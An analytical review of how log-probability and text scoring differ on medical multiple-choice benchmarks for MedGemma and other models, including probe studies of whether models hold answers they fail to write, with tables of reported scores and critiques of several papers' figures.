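The reported scores are close to the expected ones. For the first three changes, they are a few points higher, which would happen if the model sometimes kept choosing the same letter instead of the same option.

The same mistake would inflate the share of changed answers. If Sadanandan and Behzadan compared letters without converting them back to the original order, a model that kept choosing the same option would count as changing its answer every time the options moved. The last row of the table also suggests this mistake, because more than a third of answers supposedly changed while accuracy stayed exactly the same. That would be a strange coincidence if the model was really switching options, but it's what happens when the model sticks with wrong options that get new letters.

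In their own voting test, they ran the direct method on 1,000 questions in four orders, converted the letters back and took a majority vote. Accuracy averaged 45.1% across the orders, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, much higher than the average of about 29% for the original order and the three full reorderings in the table. The voting test is more credible because they describe its conversion step.

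Other figures from the reordering experiment can't be right as published. The loss from swapping wrong options is 8.9 points in the text but zero in the table. In another table, MedGemma gave a different answer for each of five option orders on 16.9% of questions, but each question has only four options. An unreadable reply could count as a fifth answer, but these were too rare to produce 16.9%.

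Some position bias is still likely. In the voting test, the average agreement across orders was 70.0%, so the model's answer changed with the order on many questions. The majority vote scored 49.0%, nearly 4 points above the average for a single order. Its 95% confidence interval, 46.0% to 52.1%, includes letter scoring's 51.8%. So even within this paper, a modest improvement to text scoring makes the gap uncertain.

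### MedGemma's text scores elsewhere

Sellergren and colleagues report that MedGemma 4B scored 55.7% on MedMCQA with written answers, which is 8.1 points above Sadanandan and Behzadan's direct score and 3.9 points above their letter score. Both studies used 4,183 validation questions, and Sellergren and colleagues ran each question once at a temperature of 0. With that many questions, sampling error is about 1.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps.

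The developers also tested Gemma 3 4B, the general model that MedGemma is based on, and it scored 45.7%. Sadanandan and Behzadan's 47.6% for MedGemma is closer to this score than to the developers' score for MedGemma, which suggests that their direct prompt didn't elicit the model's best performance. Google's team has an interest in a high score, but it also knows which question format it used in training, and testing with a similar format could raise the score by several points.

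The developers report 72.4% for the 27B model, 7.9 points above the letter score of 64.5%. This comparison is looser because the 72.4% is for the text-only version and was obtained with test-time scaling, which means spending extra computation on each answer, for example on longer reasoning. The extra computation probably accounts for some of the gap.

Nananukul and Kejriwal got much higher text scores on a sample of 1,000 MedMCQA questions, with 73.0% for MedGemma 4B and 79.7% for MedGemma 27B. On MedQA, the 4B model scored 85.6%, which is 21.5 points above the 64.1% in the developers' paper. Both evaluations used the same test set and temperature 0. The higher score would put MedGemma 4B level with GPT-OSS 20B, a general model from OpenAI with about five times as many parameters, which scored 85.3%.

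They ran the two MedGemma models through dr7.ai, a third-party service, because the service they used for the other models didn't offer MedGemma. They describe dr7.ai as serving the released MedGemma weights, but they don't explain why the scores are so far above the developers' own. The service might have run a different model or added instructions, or their prompt might have worked unusually well. Their PubMedQA score for the 4B model, 74.8%, is close to the developers' 73.4%, but this offers little reassurance because all 14 models they tested scored between 74.8% and 81.6% on that benchmark.

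These scores are weak evidence about the gap until somebody reproduces them on the released weights. They do show that published text scores for MedGemma 4B on MedMCQA vary widely, now ranging from 35.7% to 73.0%. That spread is 37.3 points, while the gap that supposedly shows unexpressed knowledge is 4.2 points.

The gap would be −3.9 points using the 55.7% from the developers' text protocol. This doesn't show that text scoring is better than letter scoring, since a better prompt could also raise the letter score. If the developers' prompt makes MedGemma start its reply with a letter, both methods should give about 55.7%, and the gap should be close to zero. None of these papers reports letter scores with that prompt.

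### Questions about medical images

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) compared the two methods on questions about medical images, such as whether a pathology slide shows a certain kind of tumor. They tested three general vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on the pathology dataset PATH-VQA and the radiology datasets SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Their log-probability method, which they call option-likelihood scoring, selects the candidate answer with the highest log-probability given the image and question.

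Average accuracy over the nine model-dataset pairs was 59.8% with written answers and 64.4% with option-likelihood scoring. The gap of 4.6 points is close to MedGemma's 4.2, and option-likelihood scoring gave higher accuracy in eight of the nine pairs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that generation suppresses some correct answers. They also trained probes on the models' internal states. The probes scored higher still, but they learn from labelled examples and raise separate questions.

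The method used to write the answers accounts for some of this. Qwen3-VL 8B wrote its answers by sampling at temperature 0.7. On yes/no questions, the cost of sampling is easy to estimate. Let $c$ be the share of questions on which the model's top option is right, and let $s$ be how often sampling picks the other option. If $s$ is the same whether the top option is right or wrong, the expected loss compared with greedy decoding is

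$$\text{loss} = s\,(2c - 1)$$

On PATH-VQA, which consists of yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL scored 67.2% with option-likelihood scoring and 59.0% with written answers. Assuming the more likely option is correct 67.2% of the time, sampling the less likely option 24% of the time would by itself explain the whole 8.2-point gap.

That is probably too high. The sampling settings dropped the second option whenever the first had a probability of at least 80%, so a loss that large would require the model to be unsure about most questions. Models also tend to be less sure when they are wrong, which makes the loss smaller. Sampling may still explain a few of the 8.2 points.

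LLaVA 7B, an older model, has the largest gap, 13.6 points on VQA-RAD. It scored 42.6% with text scoring and 56.2% with log-probability scoring. Most questions in that dataset have only two real options, so guessing would score about 50%. A text score below that suggests that many replies were unreadable or in the wrong format. Log-probability scoring always selects one of the options, so a model that can't follow the format still gets points for guessing. Much of LLaVA's gap may come from this, since its log-probability score is not far above 50%.

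LLaVA is also the exception among the nine pairs, scoring 49.6% on PATH-VQA with written answers and 45.8% with option-likelihood scoring. Both scores are near the 50% expected from guessing, so the difference doesn't mean much medically. But it contradicts the claim by Nourbakhsh and colleagues that option-likelihood scoring gives an upper bound on what prompting can extract.

LLaVA's text scores aren't consistent within the paper. They are 49.6%, 45.5% and 42.6% in the comparison with option-likelihood scoring, but an appendix on prompts with solved examples lists its scores without examples as 56.0%, 50.4% and 49.4%. The appendix labels its figures as probe accuracy, but for several other models they are identical to the written-answer scores in the main results. With the appendix figures, LLaVA averages 51.9% on written answers, the same as with option-likelihood scoring. Using these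 figures for LLaVA and the main results for the other two models reduces the average gap over the nine pairs from 4.6 points to 2.4.

Llama 3.2 11B gives the most consistent result, with gaps of 2.4, 2.9 and 5.6 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used its default sampling settings. They tested the probes' lead over written answers for statistical significance but report no such test for option-likelihood scoring. Qwen3-VL's 3.6-point gap on VQA-RAD amounts to only about nine of the 263 questions.

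This is better evidence than the MedGemma study that log-probability scoring can give a higher score on medical questions. Under greedy decoding, the advantage is probably smaller than 4.6 points. It may also not hold for models like MedGemma, since none of the three models had medical training.

### Both readings from one reply

*TCMQA* has the best-controlled design for measuring the gap. It takes both answers from the same greedy reply, so the two methods share the same prompt and template. This rules out differences in prompt or template, the main suspected cause in the MedGemma study. *TCMQA* tested 29 open models with 0.27 to 14.8 billion parameters.

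The team reasons that a model that can identify the correct answer but can't follow the format will be marked wrong by text scoring and right by log-probability scoring, so the gap would measure formatting failures. This claim is narrower than Sadanandan and Behzadan's, and the design suits it well.

The leaderboard has no separate column for log-probability accuracy. It lists text scores from 19.0% for Gemma 3 270M to 78.0% for Qwen2.5 14B, on 38,279 questions from Chinese licensing exams in traditional medicine. The team has released the models' outputs for every question, so other researchers may be able to calculate the 29 gaps.

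A fair comparison of log-probability and text scoring has to exclude the 2,386 questions with more than one correct option, leaving 35,893. The log-probability method picks a single letter, so it gets all of the excluded questions wrong by design. Its maximum score on the full set is therefore 93.8%, while text scoring has no such limit.

The text extraction would also need checking. The software treats every letter from A to E in the reply as part of the answer. Taken literally, this rule would extract both A and B from "Answer: B", because "Answer" starts with an A, and would mark the reply wrong when the correct answer is B. Log-probability scoring could then give higher scores because of the extraction rule, even if the model had followed the instructions reasonably well. Replies in Chinese would mostly avoid the problem.

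This version of log-probability scoring can also fail to produce a valid answer. It uses only the most probable first tokens and treats any answer letter outside that list as having zero probability. If none of the five letters is on the list, it cannot rank them.

The paper gives one hint of how common formatting failures are. On questions with several correct options, Gemma 3 270M named an average of 0.90 options per reply, so at least 10% of its replies contained no letter. It is the smallest model tested, and stronger models probably fail this way less often.

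### MedQA

None of these evaluations reports both a text score and a letter score on MedQA. Subtracting one paper's text score from another's letter score would not reliably measure the gap, because text scores for the same model differ between papers. For example, a letter score of 75% for MedGemma 4B would be 11 points above the developers' text score but 11 points below Nananukul and Kejriwal's.

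The MedMCQA results may not carry over to MedQA. Writing out the reasoning could help more on MedQA's patient cases than on MedMCQA's short factual questions. First-token letter scoring leaves out that reasoning, so the gap would tend to shift in favor of text scoring on MedQA.

MedQA is large enough to detect a gap of the size reported on MedMCQA. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 20% of the 1,273 test questions, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 2.5 points. Establishing a gap of 1 or 2 points would take a larger test.

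### The gaps side by side

A positive gap means log-probability scoring gave the higher score. For four of the MedGemma rows, the two scores come from different papers, so those gaps also reflect differences in prompts, samples or model versions. All the log-probability scores for MedGemma are from Sadanandan and Behzadan.

| Model | Benchmark | Log-probability | Text | Gap | Protocol for the text score |
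|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | MedMCQA | 51.8% | 47.6% | +4.2 | Sadanandan and Behzadan, direct prompt, greedy |
| MedGemma 4B | MedMCQA | 51.8% | 41.9% | +9.9 | Sadanandan and Behzadan, chain of thought, greedy, 256 tokens |
| MedGemma 4B | MedMCQA | 51.8% | 55.7% | −3.9 | Sellergren and colleagues, temperature 0 (different paper) |
| MedGemma 4B | MedMCQA | 51.8% | 73.0% | −21.2 | Nananukul and Kejriwal, 1,000 questions, third-party service (different paper) |
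| MedGemma 27B | MedMCQA | 64.5% | 72.4% | −7.9 | Sellergren and colleagues, text-only version, test-time scaling (different paper) |
| MedGemma 27B | MedMCQA | 64.5% | 79.7% | −15.2 | Nananukul and Kejriwal, 1,000 questions, third-party service (different paper) |
| LLaVA 7B | PATH-VQA | 45.8% | 49.6% | −3.8 | Nourbakhsh and colleagues, greedy |
| LLaVA 7B | SLAKE | 53.7% | 45.5% | +8.2 | Same |
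| LLaVA 7B | VQA-RAD | 56.2% | 42.6% | +13.6 | Same |
| Llama 3.2 11B | PATH-VQA | 62.2% | 59.8% | +2.4 | Nourbakhsh and colleagues, default settings |
| Llama 3.2 11B | SLAKE | 72.8% | 69.9% | +2.9 | Same |
| Llama 3.2 11B | VQA-RAD | 72.1% | 66.5% | +5.6 | Same |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | PATH-VQA | 67.2% | 59.0% | +8.2 | Nourbakhsh and colleagues, sampled at temperature 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | SLAKE | 77.3% | 76.6% | +0.7 | Same |
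| Qwen3-VL 8B | VQA-RAD | 72.4% | 68.8% | +3.6 | Same |
| 29 open models | TCMQA | Not listed | 19.0% to 78.0% | Unknown | *TCMQA*, greedy, 16 tokens, both answers from one reply |

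## Whether a higher log-probability score shows hidden knowledge

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that many of MedGemma's apparent errors come from output formatting and not from missing knowledge. Their argument needs three premises:

- The model ranks the right option first more often than it writes it.
- The difference is too large to be chance.
- A model can only rank the right option first if it knows the answer.

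If all three are true, the model knows some answers that it fails to write.

MedGemma's log-probability score may not be higher than its text score, since its developers reported a higher score from written answers than Sadanandan and Behzadan got from the log-probabilities of the answer letters. If a higher log-probability score showed hidden knowledge, a higher text score would strangely imply that a model wrote correct answers without knowing them. All seven chat models that Wang and colleagues tested on MMLU scored higher on written answers. A simpler explanation is that both methods measure a model's knowledge imperfectly, and either can miss more of it than the other.

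Sampling error can't explain the 4.2-point gap. If exactly one method is right on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, and the gap is $g$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

With scores of 51.8% and 47.6%, $d$, the share of questions that only one method answers correctly, can be at most 99.4%. At that maximum, the standard error of the gap on 4,183 questions would be 1.5 points, and the 4.2-point gap is 2.7 times that. The gap therefore probably has a systematic cause, but that cause could be a difference between the two prompts rather than hidden knowledge.

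The claim that ranking requires knowing is the weakest part of the argument.

### Ranking the right option first without knowing the answer

A model can get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the other options. In the asthma question, it might know only that pneumonia usually shows on an X-ray and that a pulmonary embolism doesn't cause three months of wheezing. It would then have a 50% chance of picking asthma. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among $m$ remaining options on the rest, then

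$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1 - k}{m}$$

A model would score 51.8% if it knew about 36% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest. It would get the same score if it knew only about 4% and, on the rest, always ruled out two wrong options and guessed between the other two.

Ruling out wrong options can also produce a gap between the two scores, even if the number of known answers stays the same. Suppose MedGemma knows 30% of the answers under both methods. If it guessed among all four options on the rest, it would score 47.5%. If it first narrowed the options to about 3.2 on average, it would score 51.8%.

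The options can also contain cues. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) tested a rule that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in MedMCQA's training data. The rule scored 28.1%, compared with 25.0% for guessing, so this cue helps, but only slightly.

Some models' training data may have included the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the two MedGemma models reconstructed 15.5% and 17.9%. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. If the same gap applied to MedGemma, familiarity with the questions would add at most 1.3 points to its overall score. Even that may overstate the effect of memorization, because a model can also infer a question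 from distinctive options.

When the prompt lists the options, elimination, cues and memory raise text scores as well as log-probability scores, which makes both weaker evidence of knowledge. The forced choice raises only log-probability scores, because that method records an option even when the written reply has none. For MedGemma this advantage is tiny, because guessing on the 1.4% of direct replies without a readable answer would add about 0.35 percentage points.

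### Ranking every plausible answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, developed a stricter test. They also define knowledge as ranking, but over all plausible answers instead of a short list. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including different wordings, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function $S$ gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

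$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q, a) > S(q, w)\big]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages $K_q$ over different phrasings of the question, but Gekhman and colleagues used one phrasing per question to save computation. They also define $K^*$, which is 1 if the model ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

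One of the study's questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives four sets of scores from Gemma 2 9B for two correct and four wrong answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
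|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Knowledge** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than any wrong answer except "BMW", but less likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of the four wrong answers, so it gets 3 of the 8 pairs right. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. It gives neither correct answer a score above 0.5, but only the order of the scores matters.

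### Internal and external scores

Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring function *external* if it uses only the model's token probabilities. They tested three of these:

- The probability of writing the answer, which ranks answers in the same order as the sum of log-probabilities in option-text scoring.
- The same probability adjusted for the answer's length.
- The probability that the model calls the answer correct when a prompt shows it the answer and asks.

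An *internal* function can use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer to produce its token probabilities. The researchers used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from those states.

A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal function ranks answers better than every external one. Averaged over all questions, this means

$$\bar{K}(\text{internal}) > \max_{S \,\in\, \text{external}} \bar{K}(S) + \Delta$$

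where $\Delta$ is a margin that makes the difference statistically significant.

Log-probability scoring of a medical exam is external under this definition. A question with one correct option and three wrong ones gives three correct-wrong pairs. The correct option ranks first only if all three pairs are in the right order. Log-probability accuracy is therefore the average $K^*$ of an external scoring function, with the exam's three wrong options as $W$.

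MedGemma scores 51.8% when its answers are taken from token probabilities and 47.6% when they are taken from generated text. Because that text is itself generated from token probabilities, a gap of any size between the two scores can't show hidden knowledge in the sense of *Inside-Out*. That would require a score computed from the model's internal states to be higher than 51.8%.

### How much hidden knowledge they found

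Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used roughly 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. These questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess.

For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled another 1,000. A judge model graded all of these answers against the answer key. On 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it to the candidates.

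The probe's training data came from 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. Each question supplied that correct answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the right answers had come from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't, the probe might have learned to identify familiar questions instead of correct answers.

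The probe beat the best external function for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its average lead was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These differences are relative, so a 40% lead could mean a $K$ of 0.70 rather than 0.50. The best external function was always asking the model whether an answer was correct. This worked especially well for Llama, which is why Llama's hidden knowledge looks small.

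For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, even though the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 samples. The share was still 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also produced no other correct wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

The probe probably measured more than how likely an answer was. In its training data, the correct answers were the model's greedy choices and the wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, so a probe that had learned to prefer likely answers would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom.

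The comparison also favors the probe because it learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the three external functions had no such training. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external function, and three is a small sample. An external method with solved examples in the prompt might close some of the gap. The models are also small and old, and none of the questions is medical.

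*Inside-Out* also contains a comparison close to the accuracy gap between log-probability and text scoring. The researchers compared greedy answers with the sampled answer that had the highest total probability, and with the one the probe ranked highest:

| Model | Greedy answer | Most probable sampled answer | Probe's choice | Probe's choice with the reference answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
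| Llama 3 8B | 22.1% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.8% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 27.6% |

Choosing by probability beat greedy decoding by 0.5 points for Gemma, the model with the most hidden knowledge, and by 1.5 points for Llama, which had the least. With only three models, this may be coincidence, but it gives no reason to use the gap between log-probability and text scores as a measure of hidden knowledge.

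### Probes on medical images

*MedProb* tests for hidden knowledge in a medical setting by comparing a probe with both written answers and option-likelihood scoring. The probe predicts the correct option from the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained the probe on up to 1,000 labelled questions from the same dataset, without changing the model.

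The probe averaged 78.6% over three models and three datasets. Option-likelihood scoring averaged 64.4%, so the probe led by 14.2 points. The lead varied a lot between datasets:

| Model | PATH-VQA | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | +38.8 | +14.3 | +10.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | +24.0 | +9.6 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +19.0 | +6.8 | +1.5 |

Nearly two-thirds of the total lead comes from PATH-VQA, and the average lead on the other two datasets is 7.7 points. On PATH-VQA, the probes scored between 84.6% and 86.2% for all three models, including LLaVA, whose option-likelihood score was below the 50% expected from guessing. Such different models are unlikely to have almost equal knowledge of pathology, so the probes may have learned a pattern in the questions that has little to do with the model.

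Nourbakhsh and colleagues checked how much the image mattered by retraining the probe with a blank image or with an image from another question:

| Model | Dataset | Correct image | Blank image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | SLAKE | 82.4% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | VQA-RAD | 76.0% | 68.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | SLAKE | 84.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | VQA-RAD | 75.3% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

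The probes scored higher with the correct image in every case, so they used it. But on VQA-RAD, the probes given a blank image scored about as well as the same models did when given the real image and asked to write their answers (66.5% for Llama and 68.8% for Qwen). A probe can evidently learn a lot from the wording of the questions alone about which answers tend to be right. The table has no results for PATH-VQA, where this control matters most.

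In another test, Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave two models labelled examples too, fine-tuning them on a dataset's full training set before training a probe on 1,000 examples from it. Written answers still trailed the probe by 5.2 points on SLAKE and 10.8 points on VQA-RAD, but they caught up on PATH-VQA. The researchers attribute the PATH-VQA result to that dataset's yes/no format. The result also suggests that much of the probe's original lead on PATH-VQA came from its training examples. The remaining leads on the other two datasets are better evidence of information missing from the models' written answers.

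The probes transferred poorly. Those trained on PATH-VQA scored from 52.9% to 57.4% on the two radiology datasets. Those trained on VQA-RAD did better on SLAKE, which is also a radiology dataset, scoring 71.3% and 75.2% for two models but only 54.7% for LLaVA. If the probes were detecting a general signal for the right answer, they should have worked better on new kinds of image.

The study also included MedGemma, but the results it reports for the 4B model conflict. In a table, MedGemma 4B's probe accuracy is 4.9 points below Gemma 3 4B's, while an appendix describes MedGemma as ahead from the early layers on.

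Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, or that this information amounts to clinical knowledge. They still conclude that the main bottleneck is "how that knowledge is elicited". Their controls support the weaker claim that the hidden states contain some useful information about the images that the models' answers don't reflect.

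### Predicting errors on medical text

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, studied Gemma 3 4B, the general model on which MedGemma 4B is based. They used probes on one hidden state, taken just before the model answered, to predict whether a judge model would mark the answer wrong. They used nine sets of medical questions, including MedQA without its answer options.

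Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an average AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When they were tested on a different medical dataset, the average fell to 0.56. Training on eight datasets and testing on the ninth raised it to 0.63. Keeping only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in each hidden state raised it to 0.69, and a random choice of 250 did almost as well, at 0.68. When Jafar and colleagues trained probes on medical questions and tested them on reading comprehension, or the reverse, the AUC was about 0.5.

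So Gemma's hidden states contain a weak signal of coming errors, but this doesn't show that they contain the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can represent that an answer is wrong or uncertain without knowing the correct one.

### Trained heads on MedMCQA

Mantha tested how well hidden states could answer MedMCQA questions without the model writing anything. A *frozen* language model, one whose weights don't change, turned the question and each option into separate vectors. Two small trained networks, or *heads*, mapped those vectors into a shared space. The system then chose the option whose vector $a_k$ was closest in direction to the question's vector $s$:

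$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_k \cos(s, a_k)$$

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Most common correct answer in training, question ignored | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B vectors without trained heads | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B with trained heads | 41.7% |
| Granite-4.2-3B with trained heads | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with trained heads | 46.0% |

The scores are for 3,842 validation questions. Mantha had removed questions with options such as "all of the above". In a separate control, pairing each question with another question's options lowered average accuracy to 24.2%, so the heads were using the question.

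It is less clear how much medical knowledge the frozen models supplied. The heads had 23 to 94 million weights and were trained on 134,416 exam questions, so they could have learned many medical associations themselves. About 64.5% of those questions had the same correct answer as at least one other training question. With Qwen3-8B, the system scored 57.3% on questions held out from the training data but 46.0% on the official validation questions. Mantha attributes the difference to answers repeated from training and to a different mix of subjects.

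The heads also did badly on questions with words such as "not" or "except". Qwen3-8B scored 34.9% on these and 48.7% on the rest. A likely reason, which Mantha didn't test, is that the system picks the option most closely associated with the topic, which is the wrong answer when a question asks, for example, which drug does *not* treat asthma.

These results don't show hidden knowledge, and Mantha doesn't claim they do. Showing it would require letter scores from the same frozen models on the same questions. A current 8-billion-parameter model might well get above 46% with letter scoring.

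### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe can be accurate because the model contains the information or because the probe learned to work out the answer from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to separate these explanations. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which every word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn those labels only by memorising them. The *selectivity* of a probe is

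$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task. But the large network learned the random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Researchers therefore usually answer the objection by using a simple probe and reporting a control.

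Researchers still dispute how to interpret these controls. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), replacing the trained language model with a random one substantially lowered accuracy on a control task. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the hidden states, so subtracting it doesn't cleanly remove the probe's own learning. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described given the hidden states, which penalizes complicated probes.

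The right control also depends on the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes on hidden states from different points in a chain of thought. A probe could have done well by recognising only the position, so the control probes had labels that depended only on position. All 50 main probes beat the control that tested for differences within a position. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

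For factual questions, keeping the test facts out of the probe's training data is a strong safeguard. A linear probe trained on 2,000 questions about other people, books and products can't learn whom one person married, only what correct answers tend to have in common inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues also drew the wrong answers from the model's own samples, which makes superficial differences between right and wrong answers less useful to the probe. These two precautions make their evidence for hidden knowledge stronger than the medical evidence. In MedMCQA the same answers recur across questions, and in the image datasets a probe can do fairly well without seeing the image.

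### Why a model may not write the answer it ranks first

Under the agreement condition, a model can fail to write the letter it gives the highest probability only if the two scoring methods use different prompts, the reply is sampled, or the reply doesn't begin with its answer letter.

The best-supported explanation for a higher log-probability score is that the model is about to write something other than an answer letter when the letters are ranked, as Llama 3.1 8B was on nine out of ten MMLU questions in one set-up. The ranking and the model's eventual answer then come from different points in the text.

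Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer when answers are several tokens long. Suppose a model is given the asthma question without lettered options, and its probability for the first word is 0.40 for "Chronic" and 0.30 for "Asthma". If "obstructive pulmonary disease" follows "Chronic" half the time, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.20. Greedy decoding starts with "Chronic" and may produce the wrong diagnosis, although "Asthma" is the more probable complete answer. Gekhman and colleagues found evidence of this, since the most probable sampled answer was right 1.1 points more often than the greedy one. This problem can't affect letter scoring, where every answer is a single token.

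Reasoning can lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have given. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a question on organophosphate poisoning in which MedGemma correctly named atropine as the antidote but then chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. They found contradictions in 25.6% of the cases they analysed. Some of the losses they attribute to reasoning are probably extraction errors, like the cut-off reply about tuberculosis, so the number of real reversals is unknown.

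Nourbakhsh and colleagues give a similar explanation after reading 300 replies to image questions. In their main example, the model's reply gives the wrong answer, "the answer is A: yes", and then describes a lobulated, bluish mass as typical of a cartilage tumor. They say this false narrative led the model to the wrong answer, but it came after the answer and so can't have caused it. Their explanation better fits another example, in which reasoning about the brightness of fluid in a brain scan comes before the wrong answer.

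A model may also rate an answer as correct even though it would almost never generate it. In the Volvo example, Gemma had almost no chance of writing "Volvo Buses", but when a prompt proposed that answer, it assigned a probability of 0.98 to the answer being correct. This can't explain MedGemma's 4.2-point gap, because the prompt included the options under both methods. It is more relevant when the evaluator removes the options.

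## Answering without the options

An evaluator can use log-probability scoring and text scoring on the same question. Removing the options creates a different and usually harder question, because the model has to produce the answer itself (*recall*) instead of picking it from a list (*recognition*). A model that would not produce "asthma" on its own might still choose it over pneumonia when both are listed.

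The two changes can be combined in four ways:

| | Log-probability scoring | Text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt lists the options** | Evaluator compares the letters or the wording | Model writes its choice |
| **Prompt leaves them out** | Evaluator compares the wording of the options | Model writes an answer of its own |

Only the bottom right cell is a full test of recall. In the bottom left cell, the model doesn't see the options, but the evaluator still considers only four answers. In the earlier option-text example, "Asthma" was recorded as the model's answer with a probability of 0.135. If "Bronchitis", which wasn't an option, had a probability of 0.30, option-text scoring would still record asthma, but the model would probably write bronchitis. To test recall with log-probabilities, an evaluator would have to rank the correct answer against every other plausible answer, as Gekhman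 and colleagues did.

### The fall from 82.3% to 50.9%

Nananukul and Kejriwal used text scoring both with and without the options, so the difference between the two scoring methods can't explain their results. They gave 12 models from six developers 2,576 questions: the 1,273 in the MedQA test set, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets. They left out PubMedQA because its answers are always yes, no or maybe. When the models answered without the options, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each written answer with the wording of the correct option.

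Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 23 points. The token counts below are averages calculated from the totals in the paper. They include the prompt, and the counts for questions with options also cover PubMedQA.

| Model | MedQA with options | MedQA without | Fall on all 2,576 questions | Tokens per question, with options | Tokens per question, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
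| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% | 23.9 | 1,620 | 490 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 70.2% | 28.9 | 2,620 | 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 69.1% | 28.9 | 1,890 | 990 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0% | 68.9% | 29.7 | 1,950 | 1,270 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% | 37.6 | 1,620 | 180 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 55.2% | 36.8 | 5,730 | 530 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 60.8% | 31.2 | 1,820 | 570 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% | 65.6% | 27.8 | 1,680 | 400 |
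| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% | 43.1% | 40.0 | 1,810 | 210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 62.0% | 27.4 | 1,890 | 900 |
| Ministral 8B | 77.4% | 49.1% | 31.3 | 1,870 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% | 32.6 | 1,690 | 390 |

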